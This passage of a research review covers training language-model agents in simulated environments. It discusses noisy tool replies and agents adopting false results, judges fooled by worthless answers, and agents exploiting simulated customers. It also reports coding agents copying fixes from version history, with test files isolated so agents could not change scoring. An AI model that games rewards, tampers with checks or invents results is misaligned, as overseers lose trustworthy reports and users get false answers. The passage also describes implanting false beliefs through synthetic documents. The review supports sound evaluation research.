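When every attempt contained noise, the agent learned almost nothing, and it did worse even on the noisy test than the agent trained without noise. This is some of the clearest evidence that errors can ruin training even when each task's goal stays the same. It also suggests that the agent learns mostly from the clean attempts.

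The paper gives no results for each type of noise, so we can't tell whether misleading replies helped, did harm or made no difference. Judging by the agents' behaviour, NoisyAgent seems to have learned mainly to stay on task after a disruption, rather than to recognise false information. On noisy retail tasks, the smaller NoisyAgent model made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 for the model trained without noise. If it had learned to double-check suspicious replies, we would expect more calls. The researchers examined 23 tasks where NoisyAgent succeeded under noise and the original model failed. In 78% of them, the original model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the decisive action. In one case it started recommending desk lamps instead of processing a return.

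### Targeted disruptions in Qwen-AgentWorld

The tool experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* raises the same question. The agent improved on both Tool Decathlon and MCPMark only when the simulator received detailed instructions for each task. These instructions called for occasional API errors, results spread over several pages, missing intermediate results and batch operations that partly succeeded. An agent can notice all of these and respond, for example by asking for the next page, and the simulator can produce them without stating anything false.

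The gains varied by task type. On MCPMark's file-system tasks, plain training left the score at 16.7%, and the instructions raised it to 30.0%. On database tasks, plain training had already raised the score from 28.6% to 42.9%, and the instructions added less than five points. Neither changed the GitHub score. The instructions also described the hidden state, so measuring the disruptions' contribution would require training an agent with that information but no disruptions.

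### Search results that get worse

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, trained agents to answer questions with a simulated search engine whose results became less useful over time. They first fine-tuned the simulator on real search results, labelled as useful or noisy according to whether they contained enough information to answer the query. Changing a few words in the prompt then made it write either kind. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy results is

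$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities. For the 7-billion-parameter models, these were 0 and 0.75, so the probability was only 0.25 halfway through training and rose quickly after that. The reward measured how many words the agent's answer shared with the true answer, so false search results couldn't make a wrong answer count as right.

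All the agents used Google in the final test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered an average of 34.5% of questions correctly after training with the largest simulator, 32.8% after training with Google, and 30.5% after training with the smallest simulator.

Sun and colleagues credit part of the success to increasing the noise gradually. In their test, rising noise gave better results than a constant 50% for both the Qwen model (34.5% versus 32.6%) and a Llama model (36.1% versus 34.8%). But the rising schedules also contained less noise. For the Qwen model, noise rose from 0 to only 25%, averaging about 10% over training according to the formula. For the Llama model, the average was about 35%. The results could therefore mean that less noise is better. They trained no agent without noise, so the experiment can't show that noise helped.

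The published examples also show that the noisy results mostly leave out the answer instead of giving a false one. When the agent asks who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the noisy results mention prize money and other years' races. The agent can see that the answer is missing and search again. One of the "useful" results contains a worse, unplanned error. It correctly lists Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won, third. This did no harm here because the question, and so the reward, didn't depend on it.

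### Failures with a way out

Random tool failures can teach an agent the wrong lesson even when the reward is correct. An agent that retries every failed call can earn the reward if the tool happens to work the next time, while an agent that responds sensibly may still fail the task if the tool stays broken. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets in advance whether each episode allows a retry, requires a different tool or can't be completed. Individual calls can also fail openly, for example with a timeout, or return partial, outdated or false data without warning.

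RL on retail tasks with tool errors raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on 402 other tasks from 20.1% to 26.4% when tools failed. Without failures, the rate barely changed, from 64.3% to 64.5%. The training therefore made the agent more robust to failures but not better in general. The gain was larger for false data and authentication errors than for several other kinds of failure, which is a rare sign that training can also help with silent errors. However, giving the model written advice about which tools to retry or replace, without any RL, raised its success rate with failures to 36.9%, far more than RL alone did.

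Another approach rewards the agent for reporting a fault. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, replace some correct tool results with error messages or false content but keep a record of the correct call. If a stock-price tool returns "Connection error", a language-model judge rewards the agent for admitting the failure rather than making up a price. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the BFCL tool-calling benchmark rose from 56.5% to 59.9%, but its score on the benchmark's multi-turn tasks fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. The effect of the corrupted results is unknown because the training also included vague requests and distracting tools, and no comparison left the corrupted results out.

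Zhou and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with almost the same number of disturbed ones. The resulting model's accuracy on clean tasks was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on the clean examples. Each figure has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate loss or gain. The disturbances affected requests and tool descriptions, not tool results.

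### How often agents accept false results

An agent can benefit from false replies only if it sometimes rejects them, and current models often don't. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tool results containing plausible errors. For example, a search result might name a former German chancellor as the current one. They counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer:

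| Tool | Adopted the false result | Adopted it on items the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column is more worrying because these models had shown they could give the right answer. All 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

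The models often noticed the problem. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code tool, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, and usually included the correct value. But across the search and code tests, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained false results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar problem with faults in real files, databases and web services, where 6–26% of the affected runs ended in a confident fabrication. The fabrications usually began when the agent first saw bad data and accepted it.

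Yang and colleagues then tried to train the habit away. In one version, SFT included examples of agents resisting false search results. In another, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trained the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that resisted. A third used GRPO with both true and false search results and always rewarded the correct answer. The table gives the share of false search results that each model adopted:

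| Model | Before training | SFT with examples of resisting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

GRPO made two of the three models slightly more credulous, even though its rewards were correct. This is the closest to a direct test of misleading content, and it gives little support to the idea that exposure alone teaches agents to be sceptical. The test was difficult, though, because each question had one fixed false answer. Another search was unlikely to reveal the error, and the agent had to trust its own memory over the tool. When the search results were true, trusting them was the right choice.

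### Errors that nobody knows about

Whether an agent can recover from a wrong tool result depends on what it finds when it checks. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, asked agents questions about small data tables and corrupted the tools' results but not the tables. In one example, the tool assigns the highest revenue, $450,000, to Store A, but the table lists it under Store B. The amount looks reasonable, so only rereading the table reveals the mistake. Errors of this kind lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points. Retrying the task helped when only the first result was wrong. When later results could be wrong too, agents often checked and still gave the false answer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) likewise identifies persistent misleading feedback as the main danger, rather than an early error followed by accurate evidence.

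The same distinction determines what an agent can learn from errors in training. Suppose a share $q$ of episodes contain a consequential error, and the agent can correct a share $d$ of these errors by checking. If the reward is based on what is true, checking raises the success rate by $qd$. With $q = 0.10$ and $d = 0.80$, the gain is eight percentage points, which gives RL a training signal that favors checking.

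If the simulator itself made the error and has no correct record, a second query may well return the same false value, and a judge that reads only the transcript may accept it. In that case $d$ is close to zero, and checking wastes a step.

Suppose Nina Cho has three bags and her stored record lists her as a silver member, but a deliberately corrupted reply lists her as gold. An agent that charges her nothing fails the task, while one that looks her up again can charge the correct $50 and succeed. If the simulator instead invents the gold status and returns it consistently, charging nothing counts as success. The agent still practises applying the real baggage rule, but not catching mistakes. If the simulator invents a refund that the airline's policy forbids, and the judge approves it, the agent learns a false rule.

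NoisyAgent and ZeroSearch provide little evidence that a simulator's own mistakes are useful, because both methods keep the correct goal or answer separate from the corrupted replies. To test the effect of unnoticed errors, researchers would have to let those errors affect the stored state and the verdict too.

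## Wrong rewards and agents that exploit the simulator

An agent can still act sensibly after reading a false tool reply, but if the judge passes a failed attempt, RL trains the agent to repeat the failure. This can happen when a language model assigns the rewards, as in Simia, or when a program checks a database that contains a silent state error.

### What one false success does

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a refund task and three truly succeed. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. Now suppose the judge wrongly passes an attempt in which the agent told the customer that the refund had gone through but never issued it. The mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5:

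| Attempts | Correct verdicts | One failure marked as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Three real successes | +1.29 each | +1.00 each |
| The false success | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| Four other failures | −0.77 each | −1.00 each |

Training now encourages the fake refund as strongly as a real one. It also encourages the real refunds less than before and discourages the other failures more, even one in which the agent admitted that it couldn't issue the refund.

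The damage is greatest on hard tasks. If all eight attempts at a task fail and the judge marks them correctly, the agent learns nothing from it. But if the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so everything the agent learns from the task comes from the judge's mistake.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In the main comparison, the model learned to exploit the judge in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones.

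Which worthless answer a model exploits first can depend on how often the model already produces it, as well as how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates for each answer, measuring the first before RL. The answer with the highest product was the first to take over in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, but the answer the judge accepted most often was the first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to whether it could be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploitable in all three hard runs and the other in only one, because the first accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems and the second on 13%.

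The researchers had fine-tuned the model to give these answers. In a run without that fine-tuning, only 5 of 76,800 answers matched any of the patterns, and no exploitation followed. A flaw in a judge therefore does little harm until the agent triggers it by chance often enough to collect rewards.

### Stored answers that are wrong

Even a simple check against a stored answer gives wrong rewards if the stored answer is wrong. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens often when search agents train on old question sets and a fixed copy of Wikipedia. For example, the data for one such method, Search-R1, includes a question about who India's second-longest-serving chief minister is. The stored answer is Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister. An agent is therefore rewarded for ignoring its sources and guessing Gandhi, but not for finding the correct answer, Naveen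 Patnaik.

The team had a language model check the Search-R1 data, and it flagged 20.64% of the items: 12.75% for answers that change over time, 4.71% as unclear, 2.82% as factually wrong and 0.36% for mixing languages. The total probably overstates how often the rewards were wrong, because the model checked questions and answers without the documents. For example, it flagged "seventh" as the rank of India's economy because the current answer is fourth, but the agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which may well support "seventh". Also, if every attempt misses a wrong stored answer, GRPO gets no training signal from that question.

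SearchGym avoids the problem by inventing both the questions and the documents. A program creates a network of about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations, and a language model writes an article about each. The team keeps a link between two articles only if at least 5 of 15 test searches find the second one. Questions follow these links, so the documents should always contain the answer. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the questions and compared it with published agents built on the same model:

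| Training method | Average on seven question sets | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | 58.6% | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| ASearcher, local documents | 56.6% | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| ASearcher, live web | 54.6% | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| Search-R1, PPO | 52.6% | – | – |
| ZeroSearch | 39.9% | – | – |

GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch test open-ended research on the live web, and a question counts as solved if any of four attempts is right. SearchGym beats the web-trained agent by 4 of 103 questions on GAIA and by a much larger margin on xbench-DeepSearch. Like the *PhantomEnvironments* results, these scores suggest that a consistent invented world can train an agent for real searches.

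The scores are weaker evidence that correct rewards caused the improvement. SearchGym's agent could also open full pages, trained on easier questions first, and finished with 200 training steps on real benchmark questions. Removing either page access or the ordering by difficulty lowered the team's combined score by about five points. The choice of RL algorithm may matter even more, since Search-R1 scored 39.7% when trained with GRPO and 52.6% with PPO. The comparison with ZeroSearch also doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of ZeroSearch's simulated search results.

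Zhang and colleagues saw in Search-R1's public logs that its training collapsed after about 160 steps, and they blame wrong rewards. They didn't test this explanation by training Search-R1 again on corrected questions.

### Customers who break their own rules

A program that correctly checks the final database can still reward an agent that had too much help. In a customer-service task, the simulated customer might reveal a key fact before the agent asks for it, or accept any alternative as soon as the agent struggles. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "illusory success" as a completed task in which the simulated customer broke at least one of its rules.

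With five existing methods of simulating customers, between 48.1% and 60.6% of successes were illusory in this sense, compared with 33.6% with ARGUS. ARGUS keeps a list of the simulated customer's unfinished goals and updates it before writing each message, so the customer is less likely to omit a request or drop a condition.

"Illusory" is too strong for some of these cases, because the judge checks for twelve kinds of error, including formatting faults and stalled conversations, and many of these wouldn't help the agent. Qwen3-235B both played the agent and judged the customer.

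Customers who forget a request or leave early can make a competent agent fail, so better-behaved customers can raise an agent's success rate as well as lower it. When Qwen3-235B also played the customer, switching from the standard simulator to ARGUS's better-behaved customers lowered success on airline tasks from 47.2% to 42.4% but raised it on retail tasks from 50.4% to 64.4%. In the refund example, wrongly marking one of the three real successes as a failure would change its advantage from +1.29 to −0.58.

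All of these figures come from test conversations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that RL based only on task success could teach agents to exploit such customers, but they did not train agents to test this.

### How an agent finds the simulator's mistakes

As described earlier, RL favours behaviour that the simulator overrates, so an agent tends to return to situations where the simulator errs in its favour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ such that

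$$\hat J(\pi_1) > \hat J(\pi_2) \quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2),$$

where $\hat J$ is a policy's expected reward in the simulator and $J$ its expected reward in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is for a language-model agent. The theorem concerns whether such a pair exists, and training may not find it.

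The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a video game where monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and trained a neural network to predict what happens next. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions, rewarding it for every time step it survived. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements don't work in the real game.

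Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the simulator's temperature, so that a trick that depends on one particular prediction works less reliably. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Survival in the simulator | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 steps | 193 steps |
| 0.50 | 2,060 steps | 196 steps |
| 1.00 | 1,145 steps | 868 steps |
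| 1.15 | 918 steps | 1,092 steps |
| 1.30 | 732 steps | 753 steps |

An agent that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. The best result came from a temperature that made the simulator harder than the real game. At higher temperatures, the simulator was too hard for the agent to learn as much.

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. These results aren't really a case of an agent exploiting its simulator. The agent could read the simulator's internal state, which probably made the simulator easier to exploit. An agent trained with a language-model simulator normally sees only the simulator's replies.

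### Exploitation with language-model simulators

The closest recent parallel is an experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates customer-service tasks backed by real databases. *LOGIGEN* trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. The copy trained with the more predictable customer, at 0.1, learned faster and earned higher rewards during training.

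The researchers then had GPT-4.1 play the customer instead of DeepSeek. The low-temperature agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply, while the other agent's scores held steady or improved and eventually overtook it. The low-temperature agent's scores showed no decline when DeepSeek played the customer.

This method computes the reward by comparing databases, so grading errors can't easily explain the result. The paper suggests that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek. It doesn't measure how often this happened, and the agent may just have overfit to DeepSeek's writing style. Either way, the agent learned habits that depended on its simulator even though the final check was accurate. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would perform with real customers.

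Agents could also exploit the overly agreeable simulated users described earlier. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to seek the user's approval instead of completing the task. In their survey of text simulators, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents' success dropped sharply when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer.

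Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for reward hacking in *GenEnv* and reported no signs of it. Their simulator learned to write tasks that the agent would solve about half the time, and rewards and validation scores rose together. However, the simulator writes tasks rather than replies to the agent's actions, and the reward compares the agent's answer with a reference, so the agent had few chances to influence the simulator.

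*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested whether a model that searches for loopholes in simulated rules had merely learned what its simulator tends to reward. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans. Both plans in a pair were written for the same prompt, but only one had scored, and the model couldn't reliably tell which. The paper presents this as evidence that the loopholes are not simply products of what the simulator tends to reward. But an agent can learn a behaviour through RL without understanding why it earns a reward, so it could exploit a simulator without being able to predict how the simulator will score a plan.

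### Checks that run code

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from loopholes in the environment. Reward flaws usually require a better definition of success, and loopholes usually require repairs to the environment, although the two categories overlap.

Executable checks mainly address wrong rewards. In *LOGIGEN*, a program compares the final database with the correct one and counts the rows that appear in only one of them, ignoring record numbers and timestamps. The agent succeeds only if the count is zero. For example, an agent that only claimed to have issued a refund would fail, because the database would contain no refund.

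GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so even a correct verdict on the whole attempt can reinforce mistakes made along the way. *LOGIGEN* therefore lowers the advantage of any step that moves the database further from the goal. Suppose a task starts four rows away from the correct result, and the agent is two rows away when it wrongly changes a third, which drops its measured progress from 0.50 to 0.25. If the attempt later succeeds with an advantage of +1.29, the bad step still gets +1.04, so training reinforces it only a little less than the other steps.

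These checks need a working environment and a known correct result. Li and colleagues note that each kind of software needs its own checks, which are hard to reuse elsewhere. Agents can also find loopholes in executable environments. In *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents retrieved the correct fix from a project's version history or copied finished code from leftover build files. The researchers had to remove these copies. They also isolated and restored the test files so that agents couldn't change how their work was scored.

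### Rubrics and more varied simulators

When no program can check the result, developers can replace a single overall verdict with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues used one to score each step of a simulated customer's behaviour, for example on whether the customer kept to its instructions. They then used these scores to train customer simulators with 8 billion parameters. On retail tasks, the best one scored 85.8% for good behaviour, against 73.1% for a standard simulator with 235 billion parameters.

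The small simulator is cheap to run, but training it required GPT-5.1 to grade each step. Developers could also use a rubric to discard episodes in which the customer broke a rule. Even with ARGUS, this would remove about a third of the apparent successes. The model applying the rubric can also make mistakes, which an agent might learn to exploit.

Lyu and colleagues checked a judge before training by estimating how often the model would produce each worthless answer. This took 4,000 sample answers, about 5% as many as in one RL run. But fixing the judge's flaws one at a time may not be enough. In four runs, they blocked one worthless answer with a simple rule, and each time the model exploited a different one.

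Raising the simulator's temperature is even easier, and *LOGIGEN* also suggests using several models to play the customer. Developers still have to find a setting that makes tricks unreliable without making the task impossible to learn.

### Short simulations and real interaction

Developers can also limit how many steps an agent takes in the simulator before it returns to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which training can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. In the earlier example with a 2% error per step, cutting the simulation from 20 steps to five would lower the largest possible gap in success rates from 0.33 to 0.10.

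However, an agent can't finish a 20-step task in a five-step simulation. Developers would need real starting points from the middle of tasks, and they would need to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed from the point where the simulation stops. A wrong estimate would give the agent another false reward to exploit.

Regularly collecting experience in the real environment can help correct the simulator in the situations the agent has learned to reach. For complex tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeatedly running the agent in the real environment, retraining the simulator on what happened, and training the agent in the improved simulator. Their own game was simple enough to need only one round. Li and colleagues describe a web agent, DynaWeb, that trains on simulated episodes mixed with a small share of real expert ones while its simulator continues to learn.

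A small share of real interaction can be affordable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass through 30,000 search questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 calls to a commercial search engine and costs more than $500. At the same price per call, sending 5% of the searches to the real engine would cost about $25. Real bookings or payments would be harder to include because the agent's mistakes could affect actual customers.

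Real interaction can also show when to stop training. In *LOGIGEN*, the agent got worse with other customers, but neither the training reward nor tests with the customer it had trained with showed the decline. The paper's main result has the same weakness, since DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in the best agent's training and in the *τ²-Bench* test where that agent scored 79.5%.

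## Whether agents learn to repeat the invented facts

Invented content could also reach real users more directly than through a wrong reward. An agent might repeat a false claim that it read in training, use a command option that only the simulator accepted, or get used to stating results that no tool returned. These problems come from different parts of a trajectory and need different tests:

| What the agent learns | Example | Where it usually comes from | How to test for it |
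|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature | A simulated web page that the agent repeats in its answer | Ask the agent without giving it any tools |
| A false procedure | The command `ls --newest` lists the newest files first | An action that the simulator accepted | Run the agent in real software |
| A habit of inventing results | The agent supplies a booking code that it never looked up | An agent turn that states something absent from the context | Withhold the tool's result and see what the agent reports |

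False procedures are the easiest to notice because real software rejects an unknown option with an error message, while a false fact in an answer to a customer produces no error.

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on trajectories known to contain false facts and then checked whether it repeats them without the original context. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions from memory or train on documents, so applying it to agents requires some inference.

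### What the agent's own words teach

With observations masked, what SFT teaches the agent depends on whether the content of its own thoughts and actions appears earlier in the transcript. Suppose a simulated tool returns the booking code K7QX2M and the agent then cancels booking K7QX2M. Language models are already good at copying, so the model might give each character of the code a probability of 0.99. If we treat each character as one token, the code adds very little to the loss:

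$$-6 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.06.$$

Now suppose the agent cancels K7QX2M without ever having seen the code. The model can only guess among 36 letters and digits at each position, and the code adds

$$6 \ln 36 \approx 21.5.$$

Training raises the score of each token in the training text in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. The value of $1-p$ is 0.01 per character for the copied code and 0.97 for the unsupported code. A few unsupported statements can therefore affect the model more than many copied ones.

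If every trajectory uses a different booking code, the agent can't learn to predict the next code. It can learn only to put something shaped like a booking code there, which is the habit of inventing results. If the model writing the trajectories keeps using the same value, such as 123 Main Street or US dollars, the agent can learn that value as a default.

### What masking prevents and misses

Masking does stop a model from learning to produce the masked words. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on answers about fictional authors. In one version they masked the authors' names and trained on everything else. They then asked the model about the authors:

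| Training | Responses containing a fictional author's name | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| All words | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The untrained model used the names so often because it copied them from the questions. The model trained with the names masked rarely used them, but it still learned much of what the unmasked words said about those authors. An agent's unmasked words could teach it facts about an invented customer in the same way. The effect is probably weaker for agents, because an agent that tells Nina Cho she is a regular member can copy "regular" from the masked record. The model in this experiment had no biographies to copy from, so it had to memorise them.

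An experiment with false facts comes closer to the agent's situation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a false statement in a masked prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that treated the statement as true. At all three learning rates they tried, which set how much each training step changes the model, the model soon accepted the statement when it was in the prompt. When the prompt left the statement out, the model trained at the lowest rate believed it no more than before training, but at two and four times that rate, the model had started to believe it.

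Training with masked context can therefore keep a model from repeating a falsehood outside that context, but whether it does depends on the training settings. The experiment also exposed the model to each false fact more often than most agent training would. The researchers wrote hundreds of documents about each one, while an invented customer may appear in a single trajectory. A simulated airline's refund rule could appear in thousands of trajectories, so it is closer to what the experiment tested.

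The researchers in the same study also tried to train a model to believe any statement in its prompt, including ones it had never trained on. On simple questions, the share of responses that treated a new false statement as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 statements, and to 86% after 10,000. Training on many invented tool replies might likewise make an agent more willing to accept whatever a tool returns, and agents already accept corrupted results too readily. Ordinary trajectories aren't designed to have this effect, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

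Masking also leaves the wrong content in the context, so the model still learns to predict from it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, 2026) replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary text with plausible wrong ones, which made models trained on it worse at predicting clean text. Masking exactly the wrong tokens out of the loss undid none of this damage, and one of the two models did slightly worse than without the mask. Keeping every token in the loss and marking the wrong ones in the input undid about 40% of it.

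Part of the explanation is that the mask also removed a tenth of the training targets. But the study found that plausible wrong tokens do more damage as context than as targets, and a mask leaves the context unchanged. In a further test, a more plausible wrong word did less damage as context if the following text fitted it, and more if the text didn't. This somewhat supports treating a consistent invention as less harmful than a contradictory one, such as a made-up membership level followed by the wrong charge for it. However, the experiments used general text and small models, and the people who wrote the following text never saw the wrong words.

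The mask also has to line up with the tokens. *What Broke & Why* recommends building it as each piece of the trajectory is added, then having the code check the alignment. A mask shifted by a few positions would train the agent to write parts of the simulator's replies.

### When the writer already knows the answer

Unsupported statements arise easily when one model writes an entire trajectory in a single call. Suppose the user in the trajectory, Nina, wants to cancel a trip to Chicago. A competent agent would look up her profile, find her bookings, open the right one, check the fare and date, and then cancel it. But the model may already have chosen K7QX2M as the booking code, so it can have the agent cancel that booking without looking anything up. The model then adds a reply confirming the cancellation.

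The finished conversation looks correct because the tool exists, the code has the right format, and every later turn is consistent with the cancellation. But the code never appeared in the context, so SFT trains the agent to skip the look-up and supply a code, which it would have to make up in real use.

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* requires every value in a tool call to come from the dialogue. This rule would catch this example, but it would miss knowledge that leaks through the agent's decisions. If the writer has already decided that Nina's fare is refundable, the agent may skip the eligibility check and still happen to be right, with no suspicious value anywhere. Knowledge can also leak into the agent's thoughts, as in Zeng and colleagues' programming histories, where the model that wrote the plan could see the finished project.

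Yuan and colleagues note that a language model generates each word to fit what came before, then writes the rest to fit that choice. To see what happens when the rest is fixed, as it is in observed text, they replaced 32-token stretches of human text with a model's continuation and then returned to the original. The next human token was harder to predict than after 32 random tokens, because the fluent continuation had led the model to expect something else. In a trajectory written in one call, the agent's guess about a file or a booking is never tested against fixed text in this way, because the same model also writes the reply.

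Using a separate simulator prevents the most direct leak, since the agent has to act before the reply exists. But a simulator without stored records can still make a guess look correct. If the agent makes up a booking code, a real database returns "not found", while a simulator told to give a reasonable result may invent a matching booking. Under RL, the agent could then earn a reward for guessing the code, which takes one step fewer than looking it up.

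### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Researchers have studied unsupported statements mostly in question answering. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of facts the models could already recall and facts that were new to them. According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the models learned the new facts more slowly, and learning them could make the models hallucinate more about facts they could previously recall.

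In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the answer format and scored up to 93% on this test. As it then memorised the unfamiliar answers, its score fell by about 15 points. A model trained only on familiar facts had no such drop. If agents learn in the same order, stopping SFT early may avoid much of the damage.

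Next, the team invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of them, but only the realistic names did much damage to its knowledge of real places. Learning 10,000 invented places lowered accuracy on real ones by 10.3 points when the names were realistic and by 2.1 points when they were identifiers. With a million invented places, the drops were 39 points and at most 4 points, respectively.

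The proposed explanation treats the model's memory as a set of links between subjects and answers. Training on a new subject $x$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x'$ by approximately

$$\delta_y(x') = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u \rangle\,\langle k_x, k_{x'}\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $k_x$ and $k_{x'}$ are the vectors that represent the two subjects inside the model. The model uses the vector $u_y$ to score answer $y$, and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, the last factor is large, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan. A random identifier has little in common with Milan, so the change is small.

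For simulated trajectories, this suggests that invented people, products and companies are riskier when they resemble real ones and the agent has to state facts about them from memory. Masking and copying should reduce the risk considerably. Developers could also use obviously artificial names, though this would make the trajectories somewhat less realistic.

The experiment is less informative about the habit of inventing answers. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when the model gets wrong a question it previously answered correctly. They argue that a general habit of answering without knowledge can't explain the difference in forgetting, because realistic names and identifiers exposed the model to equally unfamiliar facts. Their argument is convincing, but a model could pick up the habit from both kinds of name without forgetting anything. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced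 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that this could happen. When fine-tuned models met questions they couldn't answer, they imitated the responses that their training data had paired with unfamiliar questions. An agent trained on trajectories that fill in missing booking codes could well do the same.

One partial remedy is to train only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A model trained this way learned the answer format but only 1% of the unfamiliar facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. On general instruction data, the method caused much less forgetting than full training, but judges preferred the model's responses slightly less often (47.2% of the time against 50.5%). That could be a good trade-off for agents, which need skills from a simulated world and none of its facts, but the experiments didn't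 include any agents.

### False beliefs from repeated documents

Training on enough consistent text can make a model treat a false claim as true and act on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents per false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The trained models applied such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, although the documents looked nothing like those tasks. They mostly continued to treat the claims as true when another model disputed the claims for several turns.

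Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe in a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausible errors are therefore the most likely to last, and they are also the errors a simulator is most likely to write. However, the training was extreme because it repeated the false claims across varied documents, and this variety was an important reason the beliefs spread so far. An accidental error in one simulated search result lacks both the repetition and the variety.

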